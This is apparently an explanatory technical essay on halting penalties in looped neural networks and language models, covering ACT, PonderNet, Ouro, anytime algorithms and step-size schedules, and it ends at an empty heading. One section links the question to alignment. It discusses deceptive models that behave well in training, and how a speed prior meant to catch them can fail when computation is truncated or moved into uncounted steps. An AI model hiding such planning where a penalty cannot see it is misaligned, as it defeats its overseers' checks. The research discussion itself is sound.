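# Does a halting penalty change the inner algorithm or only the stopping time?

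## What is a halting penalty, and what might it change?

A halting penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the number of computation steps a neural network takes before answering. It applies to networks that repeat one computation and learn when to stop. Its usual purpose is to save computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, expected a network without any limit to run for as long as it could, because further steps help it avoid errors and carry no penalty.

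The penalty's effect on the rest of the network is less obvious. The network might run the same procedure it would have run without the penalty and output its answer earlier, or training might produce a different procedure suited to a short run. The two cases can look identical from the outside because the step count falls in both.

### The core, the gate and the exit distribution

An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, so an easy input and a hard one get the same amount of computation. A recurrent network applies the same layers again and again. The part that it repeats, and that does the computing, is the *core*. The core takes the network's current internal state, a long list of numbers, and returns a new one:

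$$h_t = F(h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $F$ has the same weights at every step. An output layer can turn any of these states into an answer, but an early state may not yield a good one.

Beside the core sits a *halting gate*, a small learned part that reads the current state and returns a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. In most recent designs this number is the probability of stopping at step $t$, given that the network has got that far. Multiplying these probabilities out gives the *exit distribution*, the probabilities of stopping at step 1, 2, 3 and so on:

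$$p_t = \lambda_t (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_{t-1})$$

In a network with at most three steps, the gate might return 0.2 after the first step and 0.5 after the second. The network has to stop after the third step, whatever the gate returns, so that step gets all the remaining probability.

| Step | Gate output | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
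| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | ignored | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average stopping time is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 steps.

That average can differ from the number of steps the network actually runs, which depends on how the probabilities are turned into a decision to stop. One option is to decide at random at each step, using the gate's output as the probability of stopping. The network then runs 2.2 steps on average. Another is to add up the exit distribution and stop once the total reaches a threshold. In the example the total goes 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the network at step 2, while a threshold of 0.9 stops it at step 3. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a token (a word or piece of a word) has an average of 3.7 steps out of a possible eight but runs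 all eight under a 90% threshold, because 18% of its exit probability lies on the last step.

Changing the threshold after training doesn't change the core's weights. A halting penalty applies during training, while the weights are still changing.

### Two ways to charge for steps

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks that read a sequence item by item. The core may take several steps on each item before moving to the next. ACT treats the gate's outputs as shares of a whole and adds them, so they mean something slightly different here than in the table. The network stops at the first step $N$ at which the sum reaches $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (0.01 in Graves's experiments). Without this constant, the network could never stop after a single step, because a gate output never quite reaches 1. The last step's share is the remainder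 $R$, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier shares, so all the shares add up to exactly 1.

Suppose the gate returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running sums are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the network stops at step 3, and the remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The answer is a weighted average of the three steps' answers, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The state that the network carries over to the next item is also a weighted average.

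The *ponder cost* of the item is $N + R$, here 3.3. Adding this up over all the items in a sequence gives $P$, and training minimises

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau P$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the task and $\tau$ sets the price of a step. Graves had no principled way to choose $\tau$. He tried values across several orders of magnitude and found the networks' behaviour quite sensitive to it.

Only $N$ measures computation time, but the penalty also includes $R$ because $N$ changes in whole steps and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. In the example, raising the first gate output from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves $N$ at 3 but lowers $R$ to 0.1, so $N + R$ falls from 3.3 to 3.1. Raising it to 0.5 makes the first two outputs add up to 1, so the network stops at step 2 and $N + R$ falls to 2.5. An alternative is to penalize the expected number of steps, but Graves reports that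 networks trained this way learned to run for many steps while keeping the penalty low.

Five years later Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave up the blending. Their gate works as in the table above. They score each step's answer separately, and weight each score by the probability of stopping there:

$$L = \sum_{n} p_n L_n + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G)$$

If the answers after one, two and three steps have losses of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, the first term for the three-step network is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. ACT instead mixes the three answers and computes a single loss on the mixture.

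The second term contains the time penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two match. The target, or prior, $p_G$ is a fixed geometric distribution with a constant chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at each step. With no cap on the number of steps, its average is $1/\lambda_p$, so the target average is two steps when $\lambda_p = 0.5$ and ten when $\lambda_p = 0.1$.

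With $\lambda_p = 0.5$, a cap of three steps and the remaining probability assigned to the last step, the prior is 0.5, 0.25, 0.25. The three-step network, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, has a divergence of 0.19 from this prior. A slower network, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, has a divergence of 0.52. But a network that usually stops after one step, at 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, is also penalized, with a divergence of 0.37. The prior therefore acts as a target, penalizing networks that stop too early as well as too late, whereas $\tau$ adds the same penalty for every step.

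Banino and colleagues present the term mainly as an incentive to try out many stopping times, and they deny that they set out to minimise the number of steps. But they also say that it usefully discourages pondering for longer than the prior, so it is a halting penalty wherever the network would otherwise run past the target. The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$. At 0.01, the value in their experiments, the three-step network's term of 0.19 adds about 0.002 to a loss of 0.40.

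### Loops in language models

A *looped transformer* is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that applies the same block of layers several times, so its depth depends on the number of passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its text through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22, according to Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers in two passes, according to Inc. Russia, and the company is still studying whether harder problems should get more passes. Less is public about OpenAI's Astra. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* relays a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

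A model with a fixed number of loops needs no gate, so a halting penalty applies only to models that choose their own number of loops. For those models, researchers have largely adopted the two older designs. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, groups the gate of Ouro, the looped language model that appears most often in this literature, with ACT and PonderNet.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, which runs up to four loops. Ouro uses PonderNet's exit distribution and loss, but with a uniform prior that assigns a probability of a quarter to each loop. Zhu and colleagues chose this prior because a geometric one favours early stopping and they wanted no preference about depth. The prior term therefore penalises concentrating exits on one loop rather than running more loops. In practice it still makes exits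 earlier, because later loops tend to have lower losses and, without the term, the exit probability would build up on the last loop.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPonderLM*, use something closer to a simple penalty. They first train a looped language model without a penalty, then add a ponder loss with a weight of 0.1. The model's gates assign each token a value for how strongly it continues through the loop. The ponder loss pushes the smallest tenth of these values further down, and a token leaves the loop once its value falls below 0.0001.

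### Truncation, restructuring and relocation

Suppose a clerk has to add the numbers 1 through 8 and normally takes them one at a time. The running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36, so the job takes eight steps. Now suppose someone starts charging the clerk for each step.

The clerk may stop after the sixth step and report 21, which is wrong for this column. This is *truncation*, in which the penalty leaves the sequence of internal states unchanged and the network uses an earlier one. If the column ended in two zeros, stopping two steps early would still give the right total. Similarly, a network whose last steps are idle can skip them without changing its answer.

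Or the clerk may notice that the numbers run evenly from 1 to 8 and instead compute 8 + 1 = 9, then 9 × 8 = 72, then 72 ÷ 2 = 36. That takes three steps, and the first two results, 9 and 72, are not among the old running totals. This is *restructuring*, in which the penalty changes the core, so the internal states differ. If the clerk is interrupted after the second step, the new method gives 72, which is useless, whereas the old totals got closer to the answer with each step. The new method also fails on a column like 3, 1, 7, which plain adding handles.

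*Relocation* is a form of restructuring in which work moves to a place the penalty does not count. If the charge falls on each total the clerk writes down, the clerk can add four numbers mentally, write 10, add the other four and write 36. The bill drops from eight steps to two, though every number still gets added. (Both written totals do appear in the old list, but the step that leads from one to the other is a new and bigger one.)

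In a network, the equivalent is a core that packs several old steps into a single pass. A pass through a given set of layers takes about the same machine time whatever it computes, so packing can lower hardware costs without reducing the amount of reasoning the network does.

Computation can also move between parts of a system. Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 needed 10 to 14% fewer tokens of written reasoning on some benchmarks because part of the computation moved into the loops. Whatever caused that shift, a penalty on written tokens alone would have treated the moved computation as if it had been eliminated.

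In 2016, Graves trained a network to decide whether a string of bits holds an odd or an even number of ones. He speculated that a higher $\tau$ leads the network to work through larger chunks of the string at each step, which would be relocation. He based this guess on step counts and error rates, which cannot confirm it because a truncated network also takes fewer steps.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) make much the same distinction, separating the path of internal states from the rule that picks one state to answer from. They point out that a gate trained together with the core affects both, because its exit probabilities also set how heavily each step's answer counts in the loss. One way to guarantee pure truncation is to freeze the core and train only the gate, as Zhu and colleagues do in a second stage of Ouro's training. ACT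 and PonderNet in their usual form don't guarantee this, so experiments are needed to determine whether the states change.

### Why the difference matters

Much of the interest in the question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Researchers there have proposed a *speed prior*, a preference in training for programs that do a task with less computation, as a defence against deceptive programs, which behave well during training in order to pursue other aims later. Colognese (2022), in *Deception I ain't got time for that*, argues that deception takes extra computation, and suggests building the preference with a pondering network similar to PonderNet. This works only if the penalty affects which program training selects. If the penalty only truncates, training finds the same program it would have found without it, deceptive or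 not, and that program answers at an earlier step. If the penalty relocates computation, the deceptive planning may still happen inside a single step, where the penalty doesn't count it. A similar doubt came up early in the comments on *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader suggested ACT for building a speed prior, and the reply was that it "might not actually enforce a prior", since the later steps could scale up their outputs to make up for their low weight.

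## Is the best short procedure the beginning of the best long one?

If the best ten-step procedure for a task begins with the best five-step procedure, a halting penalty that cuts a network from ten steps to five creates no training pressure to change the core, because stopping early already gives the best five-step answer. If the two procedures differ from the first step, stopping early gives a worse answer than the best five-step procedure would, and training can lower the loss by changing the core. Which case holds depends on the task and on what the procedure may do at each step. Computer scientists studied this question in ordinary algorithms decades before anyone trained a halting gate.

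### Algorithms that know their deadline

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that returns the best plan it has found so far whenever its user stops it. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished *interruptible* algorithms from *contract* algorithms. An interruptible algorithm, here called an anytime procedure, finds some answer quickly and improves it for as long as it runs, as the clerk who keeps running totals does. A contract algorithm, or fixed-horizon procedure, is given its running time in advance and needs an answer only at the end, like the clerk who computes 9 × 8 ÷ 2.

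Fixed-horizon procedures are usually much easier to design and maintain, according to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), and *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) adds that they typically use simpler data structures. It is therefore useful to turn one into an anytime procedure. Russell and Zilberstein's method runs the procedure from scratch each time with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and returns the result of the longest finished run when interrupted.

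The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. The runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps take 15 steps together, and the run of 16 would finish at step 31. A user who interrupts right before that gets the 8-step answer, although almost 31 steps have gone by. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the standard measure of this loss, the *acceleration ratio*:

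$$\mathrm{acc}(X) = \sup_T \frac{T}{\ell(X,T)}$$

Here $X$ is the schedule of runs, $T$ is the time of the interruption and $\ell(X,T)$ is the length of the longest run finished by then. In the example the ratio is 31/8, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the runs get longer. If each run is $b$ times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$, which is smallest at $b = 2$ and is 4.5 for both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. No single-processor schedule gets below 4, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach it.

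So a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. A smaller speedup is enough if the deadline is uncertain but its odds are known. Zilberstein et al. also analyzed this case in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*. But restarting requires a way to discard the current state and a place to keep the last finished answer in the meantime, and a looped network doesn't automatically have either.

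### Two steps of gradient descent

Gradient descent makes the conflict between short and long plans easy to compute. It looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly moving downhill, and each move is the local slope times a step size $\alpha$. On a quadratic function, which has the shape of a bowl, each direction has a fixed curvature $\lambda$. One step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom in that direction by

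$$1 - \alpha\lambda$$

With a curvature of 1, a step size of 1 lands exactly on the bottom. With a curvature of 9, reaching the bottom takes a step size of 1/9, and a step size of 1 would land on the other side, eight times as far from the bottom as the starting point.

If the curvatures can lie anywhere between 1 and 9, and we judge a plan by the direction in which it leaves the most error, the best single step has size 2/(1 + 9) = 0.2. This step multiplies the error by 0.8 in the flattest direction and by −0.8 in the steepest, so the worst-case error factor is 0.8. A smaller step would leave more error in the flattest direction, and a larger one would leave more in the steepest.

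Taking this step twice leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But there is a better two-step plan, and David Young found the general recipe in 1953, as Altschuler and Parrilo (2026), in *Stepsize Hedging*, recount. Two steps multiply the error by $(1-\alpha_1\lambda)(1-\alpha_2\lambda)$, a polynomial in $\lambda$ that equals 1 at $\lambda = 0$. The best plan is the one whose polynomial stays closest to zero over the whole range from 1 to 9. For a plan of $T$ steps that is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and the step sizes are the reciprocals of its roots. Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, write them out, and for curvatures from 1 to 9 their formula becomes

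$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{5 + 4\cos\left(\frac{2t+1}{2T}\pi\right)}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

For $T = 2$ this gives step sizes of 0.128 and 0.460. The error factors at curvatures 1, 5 and 9 are 0.47, −0.47 and 0.47, and the factors at curvatures in between are smaller in magnitude. On its own, the long step would multiply the error in the steepest direction by −3.14, but the short step multiplies it by −0.15, so together they shrink it to 0.47 of its original size.

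The order of the two steps doesn't change the final result, but it greatly changes the result after one step. With the short step first, the worst-case factor after one step is 0.87, compared with 0.8 for the best single step. With the long step first, it is 3.14, which is worse than taking no step. The best one-step plan also can't be extended into the best two-step plan. After a first step of 0.2, the best second step is also 0.2, and the resulting factor is 0.64.

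If both steps must have the same size, the worst-case factor after two steps is the square of the factor after one, so the size that minimises one also minimises the other. A size of 0.2 is best for any number of steps, so truncating the best long procedure gives the best short one. However, the two-step factor is 0.64, which is worse than the 0.47 achievable when the step sizes can differ.

A procedure can also get the good result without the conflict if it uses its earlier positions as well as its current one. The Chebyshev semi-iterative method, a classical scheme in Takabe and Wadayama's review, starts with the ordinary step of 0.2. For the second step, it takes another step of 0.2 and then extends the total move from the starting point by 47%. This leaves 0.80 after one step and 0.47 after two, the best possible value at both points.

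| Plan | Worst case after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 every time | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.128, then 0.460 | 0.87 | 0.47 | – |
| 0.460, then 0.128 | 3.14 | 0.47 | – |
| 0.2, then 0.118, then 0.651 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 with memory of earlier positions | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The fourth row shows the best three-step plan in one of its possible orders. This order begins with the best single step but gives a poor result after two steps.

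### Networks that reuse one block

A looped network applies the same function $F$ at every step, so it resembles gradient descent with a single step size. Weight sharing therefore favours truncation but doesn't guarantee it.

The best repeated step is 0.2 for every horizon only because the example compares plans by their error in the worst direction, whereas networks train on average losses. With two directions, of curvatures 1 and 9 and equal starting distances, the repeated step size that minimises the sum of the squared errors is 0.122 for a one-step run and 0.156 for a two-step run, and it climbs towards 0.2 as the run gets longer. Over two steps, the one-step size leaves a total squared error of 0.594, while the two-step size leaves 0.534. The difference is small, but training could still reduce the error by adjusting the one shared setting when the horizon changes.

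A shared function can also behave differently at different steps if the state records which step it is on. Suppose the state holds the current position and a counter. The function uses a step size of 0.128 if the counter is 0 and 0.460 if it is 1, then adds 1 to the counter. The network then carries out the two-step plan exactly, with the same weights at both steps. Graves's ACT supplies a flag that marks the first step on each item, which is enough for this plan. A network without such a flag could use any part of the state that changes steadily as a counter, though some training methods discourage that.

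A counter allows horizon-specific behaviour but does not require it. The method with memory also changes from step to step (it goes 47% further at the second step and 31% further at the third), but these changes depend only on how many steps it has taken, not on how many remain. The two-step plan is different because its first move makes sense only if a second follows.

In a halting network, the exit distribution supplies that information during training. Suppose a gradient-descent procedure stops after step 1 with probability $w$ and otherwise after step 2, and its loss weights the two worst-case factors by those probabilities, much as PonderNet weights its answers. If $w$ is above about 70%, the best plan is two steps of size 0.2. Below that, it is a step of 0.128 followed by one of 0.460. No compromise between these plans is optimal, so the best first step jumps from one size to the other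 at the threshold. A penalty that raised $w$ past the threshold would therefore change the best first step, and the first internal state with it. If the procedure had to use the same size for both steps and had no step counter, the best size would remain 0.2 despite the change in $w$.

### One schedule for every stopping time

Quadratics are a special case because their curvature is the same everywhere. Optimisation researchers usually want guarantees for a wider class of functions, whose curvature may vary within known limits. The conflict is milder for this class, but it still exists. If the limits are again 1 and 9, Altschuler and Parrilo's formula gives about 0.153 and 0.287 as the best two step sizes. These steps have a worst-case factor of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for two steps of 0.2.

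The gain from planning ahead gets larger with more steps. For smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have a cap on their curvature but may be nearly flat in places, textbook gradient descent with a constant step size leaves an error proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ steps. Altschuler and Parrilo's *silver schedule* brings this down to about $1/n^{1.27}$. It joins two copies of a shorter schedule with a longer step in the middle. If the cap on the curvature is 1, its first seven step sizes are

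1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41

The first three of these are the complete three-step schedule, and all seven are the beginning of the fifteen-step one. The good short procedure is therefore the beginning of the good long one here, but only at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The guarantee does not hold between those points. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *Open Problem*, proved that right after one of the long steps the error can be of the same order as at the start, no matter how many steps came before, so no bound that holds at every stopping time can shrink to zero for this schedule.

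Kornowski and Shamir also point out an easy repair, which is to return the best position found so far. The last good stopping point is always at least half as far along as the current step, so the guarantee gets worse only by a factor of about 2.4. They posed as an open problem the harder question of whether any schedule can beat $1/n$ at every stopping time if it must return the current position.

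*Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single schedule can beat a constant step size at every stopping time. The schedule is infinite and built from silver blocks, but it repeats each size of block many times before moving on to the next. The number of repeats grows roughly as the block's length to the power 1.27. In the plain silver schedule, each new longest step is more than 40% as long as all the earlier steps together. With the repeats, the long steps grow more slowly, so stopping in the middle of a block does limited damage. The error falls as $1/n^{1.119}$ at every stopping time, which is slower than with a schedule designed for a known horizon.

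Results from 2026 show that no step-size schedule can close this gap. Tsai, Fatkhullin and colleagues (2026) gave the first limits specific to the anytime setting in *Lower Bounds for Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent*. In September, Ye and Liu (2026) proved in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* that, for non-negative step sizes, the best exponents are about 1.2716 with a known horizon and 1.1195 without one. Two months later, Jeong and Hong (2026) settled the known-horizon rate up to a constant factor in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, even when negative step sizes are allowed. They also report that He and Cheng have extended the anytime limit to negative step sizes.

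Ignoring constant factors, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 230 steps with a known horizon, 480 with an anytime schedule (one that is good at every stopping time), and 1,000 with a constant step size. For a millionfold cut, the anytime schedule needs more than four times as many steps as the fixed-horizon one. The restarting method and the stored best position add only a constant overhead, so the growing gap comes from requiring the current position to be the answer. A network that reads its answer from the latest state has the same restriction unless part of the state keeps an earlier answer.

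The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a good answer and on the type of function. Tsai and colleagues also studied how to make the slope small instead of the function value. With a known horizon, the squared slope can fall as $1/n^{1.27}$, but no single schedule of positive steps beats $1/n$ at every stopping time, so the advantage over a constant step size disappears. The gap is small for functions with sharp corners, where the best rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a known horizon and $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ without one, according to *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (2026).

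### Procedures learned for a fixed number of steps

All these plans come from proofs. Training can find horizon-specific procedures too, and an early example is LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, designed to speed up a slow calculation. Sparse coding describes an input, such as a patch of an image, as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary $D$. A standard method called ISTA improves the list of pattern weights $z$ for an input $x$ by repeating

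$$z \leftarrow h\left(\alpha D^\top x + (I - \alpha D^\top D)\,z\right)$$

where $h$ shrinks every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The dictionary and the step size $\alpha$ determine both matrices in this formula. LISTA keeps the form but makes the matrices free:

$$z \leftarrow h(Ex + Sz)$$

Training then chooses $E$ and $S$ so that $z$ is close to the right code after a small, fixed number of repeats. Gregor and LeCun found that one version, modelled on a different classical method, coordinate descent, needed ten times less computation than coordinate descent itself for the same error.

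LISTA reuses the same matrices at every step, but it is not a truncated version of ISTA. Training and a short budget together produced a new inner algorithm, though it is less clear how much of the change is due to the budget. Moreau and Bruna (2016) note that the classical methods are optimal in their general class but don't exploit the structure of the particular problem or the distribution of the inputs. LISTA can exploit both, which could help with a long budget as well as a short one.

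Takabe and Wadayama ran a cleaner test, in which training could change only the step sizes of gradient descent. Their quadratics came from random matrices and had curvatures between roughly 1 and 9. They trained plans of 6 and 15 steps, and the learned sizes were close to the Chebyshev sizes for each length. The learned 6-step plan had a worst-case error factor of 0.074, compared with 0.262 for a constant step of 0.2 and 0.029 for the Chebyshev plan. Training minimised the average error, not the worst case, so this measure favours the Chebyshev plan. At step 15, the learned 15-step plan had a slightly lower average error than the Chebyshev plan, but it fell behind when both plans were repeated beyond that point.

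Their training procedure also bears on whether a long plan grows out of a short one. They trained a one-step plan first, then added a second step to the trained plan and trained both steps, and so on. Adding the second step moved the first away from the value it had reached alone. Which of the two became the long step depended on the second step's starting value.

A short horizon can also distort the choice of training settings for neural networks. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied methods that tune a learning rate (the step size of training) automatically, by running part of the training and adjusting the rate to lower the loss at the end of that part. Full training runs are too long to repeat thousands of times, so each partial run covered only about a hundred steps. The resulting rates were too small by several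 orders of magnitude, and a fixed rate tuned by hand did much better.

Wu and colleagues traced the bias to a trade-off that they could compute on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. Noise keeps the position jittering in the steep directions. A lower learning rate damps the jitter and so reduces the loss at once, but it also slows progress in the flat directions, where most of the long-run improvement lies. The better long plan keeps the rate high, which leaves the loss higher for a while, and lowers the rate near the end. Stopping that plan early would give a higher loss than the short-sighted plan, but the short-sighted plan, if extended, would take a very long time to improve the flat directions. When they optimised a schedule for the loss at step 250, they had to cap the learning rate because the loss otherwise grew enormous before coming back down.

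The conflict arose only with both the noise and the unequal curvatures. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise and let both the learning rate and the momentum vary (momentum carries over part of the previous move, so it acts as a memory), the schedule optimised for the next step was the same as the one optimised for step 250.

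## How can a penalty on stopping reach the weights that do the computing?

A shorter horizon can favour a different first step, but a network will adopt that step only if training changes the core. It isn't obvious that a halting penalty can change the core, because in PonderNet and Ouro the penalty is computed only from the exit distribution, which the gate produces. The penalty term doesn't explicitly include the answers or the core's weights. Differentiating the whole loss shows how the penalty still affects those weights.

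### The gradient has two terms

Write $\theta$ for the core's weights, $\ell_t$ for the loss on the answer after step $t$, and $\pi_t$ for the prior's probability of stopping there. With the KL divergence written out, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t p_t\,\ell_t + \beta \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{\pi_t}$$

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers this loss, and the gradient gives that direction. Both $\ell_t$ and $p_t$ depend on $\theta$, because the output layer and the gate read states that the core has produced. The product rule therefore gives two sums:

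$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \underbrace{\sum_t p_t \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{reweighting}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \left(\ell_t + \beta \log\frac{p_t}{\pi_t}\right)\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{gate pressure}}$$

(Differentiating the logarithm also adds a constant $\beta$ inside the bracket, but it cancels because the probabilities always sum to 1.)

*Reweighting* is the sum of the ordinary training signals from each answer, each multiplied by the probability of stopping at that answer. The penalty's weight $\beta$ doesn't appear in this sum, so the penalty affects it indirectly. The penalty trains the gate to stop earlier, which shifts the stopping probabilities and changes how much each answer's error counts.

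*Gate pressure* exists because the gate takes the core's state as input. Training can raise the gate's output by changing the gate's own weights or by changing the core so that it produces a different state.

### How earlier exits redistribute the training signal

Suppose a three-step network stops after steps 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a penalty changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

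| Answer after | Share of the training signal before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Step 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Step 3 | 50% | 10% |

The first answer's error now counts three times as much, and the last answer's error counts a fifth as much. These shares scale the errors, but each step's contribution to the gradient also depends on how strongly its error responds to the core's weights, so it can be larger or smaller than the step's share.

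The shift also changes what each state is trained to do. The output layer turns the first state into an answer, and the core builds the later states from it. Before the shift, 80% of the weight falls on answers that the first state only helps to prepare, compared with 40% afterwards. The second state's own answer keeps its 30%, but the weight on the answer it prepares falls from 50% to 10%. A core that uses its early steps to set up a good final answer therefore loses most of the training signal for doing so. In the two-step gradient-descent example, the best first step jumped to a new size once the chance of stopping after it passed about 70%. Training could find that new size through this reweighting.

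Reweighting doesn't always change the core. If one setting of $\theta$ gives the lowest possible loss at every step, each $\partial \ell_t/\partial\theta$ is zero there, and their weighted sum stays zero however the steps are weighted. In that case, the best short procedure is the beginning of the best long one.

Wu and colleagues encountered reweighting when they trained looped language models from scratch. Scoring every step's answer separately produced useful early exits only when they used a strong prior towards early stopping. They attribute this to the loss, in which the gate's own probabilities determine how much each step contributes.

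### How the gate pushes on the state

The gate first turns the state at step $k$ into a score $a_k$, often a weighted sum of the state's entries, and then squashes the score into the probability $\lambda_k$. Let $C_t = \ell_t + \beta\log(p_t/\pi_t)$ be the cost of stopping at step $t$, including the penalty. Differentiating the exit distribution gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = r_k\,\lambda_k(1-\lambda_k)\left(C_k - \bar{C}_{>k}\right)$$

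where $r_k$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ and $\bar{C}_{>k}$ is the average cost of the later exits, weighted by their probabilities. Training lowers the score if stopping now costs more than continuing, and raises it if stopping costs less.

A halting penalty that is negligible early in training can become decisive later, when the answers may differ much less in loss. Suppose the exit distribution is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and the three answers have losses of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. Stopping after step 1 gives a loss of 1.0, while the later exits average 0.21, so continuing lowers the loss by 0.79. A prior of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 adds a push of $1.42\beta$ towards stopping, which is only 0.014 at PonderNet's usual $\beta$ of 0.01. If the losses later become 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, the advantage of continuing shrinks to 0.016, and a $\beta$ of 0.012 is enough to outweigh it.

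When the gate is a simple weighted sum of the state, the penalty pushes the state along a single direction through the gate. The core can adapt by adding a "finished" signal, which is harmless if the output layer and later steps ignore it. But if later steps use that direction for something else, the push interferes with their computation. The penalty can therefore change the internal states without producing a new procedure.

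*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. In recurrent models adapted to visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, removing the separate halting loss generally lowered the loss on the puzzle answers. However, the halting rule stayed active both with and without this loss, so a difference in the number of steps could also explain part of the improvement.

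### What closes each route

*Detaching* a quantity means treating it as a constant during training, so no gradient flows back through it. Detaching the state before the gate reads it makes $\partial p_t/\partial\theta$ zero, which removes gate pressure but not reweighting. Other arrangements remove one or both of these effects.

| Arrangement | Reweighting | Gate pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training of gate and core | Open | Open |
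| Joint training with the gate's input detached | Open | Closed |
| Fixed loss weights, with a gate trained alongside | Closed | Open |
| Fixed loss weights, with no gate or a detached one | Closed | Closed |
| Frozen core | Closed | Closed |
| New exit threshold after training | Closed | Closed |

Fixed loss weights stop the gate from reweighting the answers, but the choice of weights still shapes the core. Popescu and colleagues compare uniform weights with geometric ones. In a six-step network, uniform weights give every answer 17% of the signal, while one of their geometric settings gives the first answer 30% and the fourth 10%. Weighting early answers more heavily in this way puts time pressure on the core without a gate.

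Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Practice Makes Fluent*, combine an explicit charge for steps with a detached gate. Their gate minimises

$$\sum_d p_d\,(\kappa_d + c\,d) - \beta H(p)$$

where $\kappa_d$ measures how far the prediction after loop $d$ differs from the final loop's prediction, $c$ is the price of a loop, and $H$ is the entropy of the exit distribution, which is larger when the exits are more spread out. They detach both the states and the values of $\kappa_d$, so this loss trains only the gate. A separate loss trains the core to produce the original model's final prediction after one loop, while keeping its own final prediction close to the original.

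In the survival game Crafter, the average selected depth of a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model fell from 3.63 loops to 2.66. The core also changed, but the loop penalty did not change it directly. The penalty could still affect the core indirectly, because the gate affects how the agent plays and the core trains on the situations the agent meets. An observer who didn't know how the training worked could easily think the penalty caused a restructuring that came from the other loss.

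Freezing the loop is simpler. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains the loop first and then fits the halting head with every other parameter frozen. *CHASE* (2026) does the same for a looped model built from Mamba layers, an alternative to transformer layers.

Lowering the exit threshold after training can only truncate the computation, because the weights are already fixed. Pagadala found that it doesn't even save computation in Ouro's released code, which runs all the loops regardless and uses the threshold only to pick which loop's state the output layer reads.

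Actually skipping loops can change the internal states of later tokens, even when the weights stay the same. In a transformer, each token looks up records, called keys and values, that earlier tokens stored at the same loop, and a token that stops early stores none at the loops it skips. Wu and colleagues measured the effect in a 140-million-parameter model with a gate, comparing it with a gateless model that ran the same number of loops. The gated model was better by about 0.02 bits per byte of text when all the records were available, but worse by 0.043 when the skipped records were missing. Reusing each stopped token's last records made it better again, by 0.019. The gated model's weights were identical in all three tests.

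### Adaptive Computation Time

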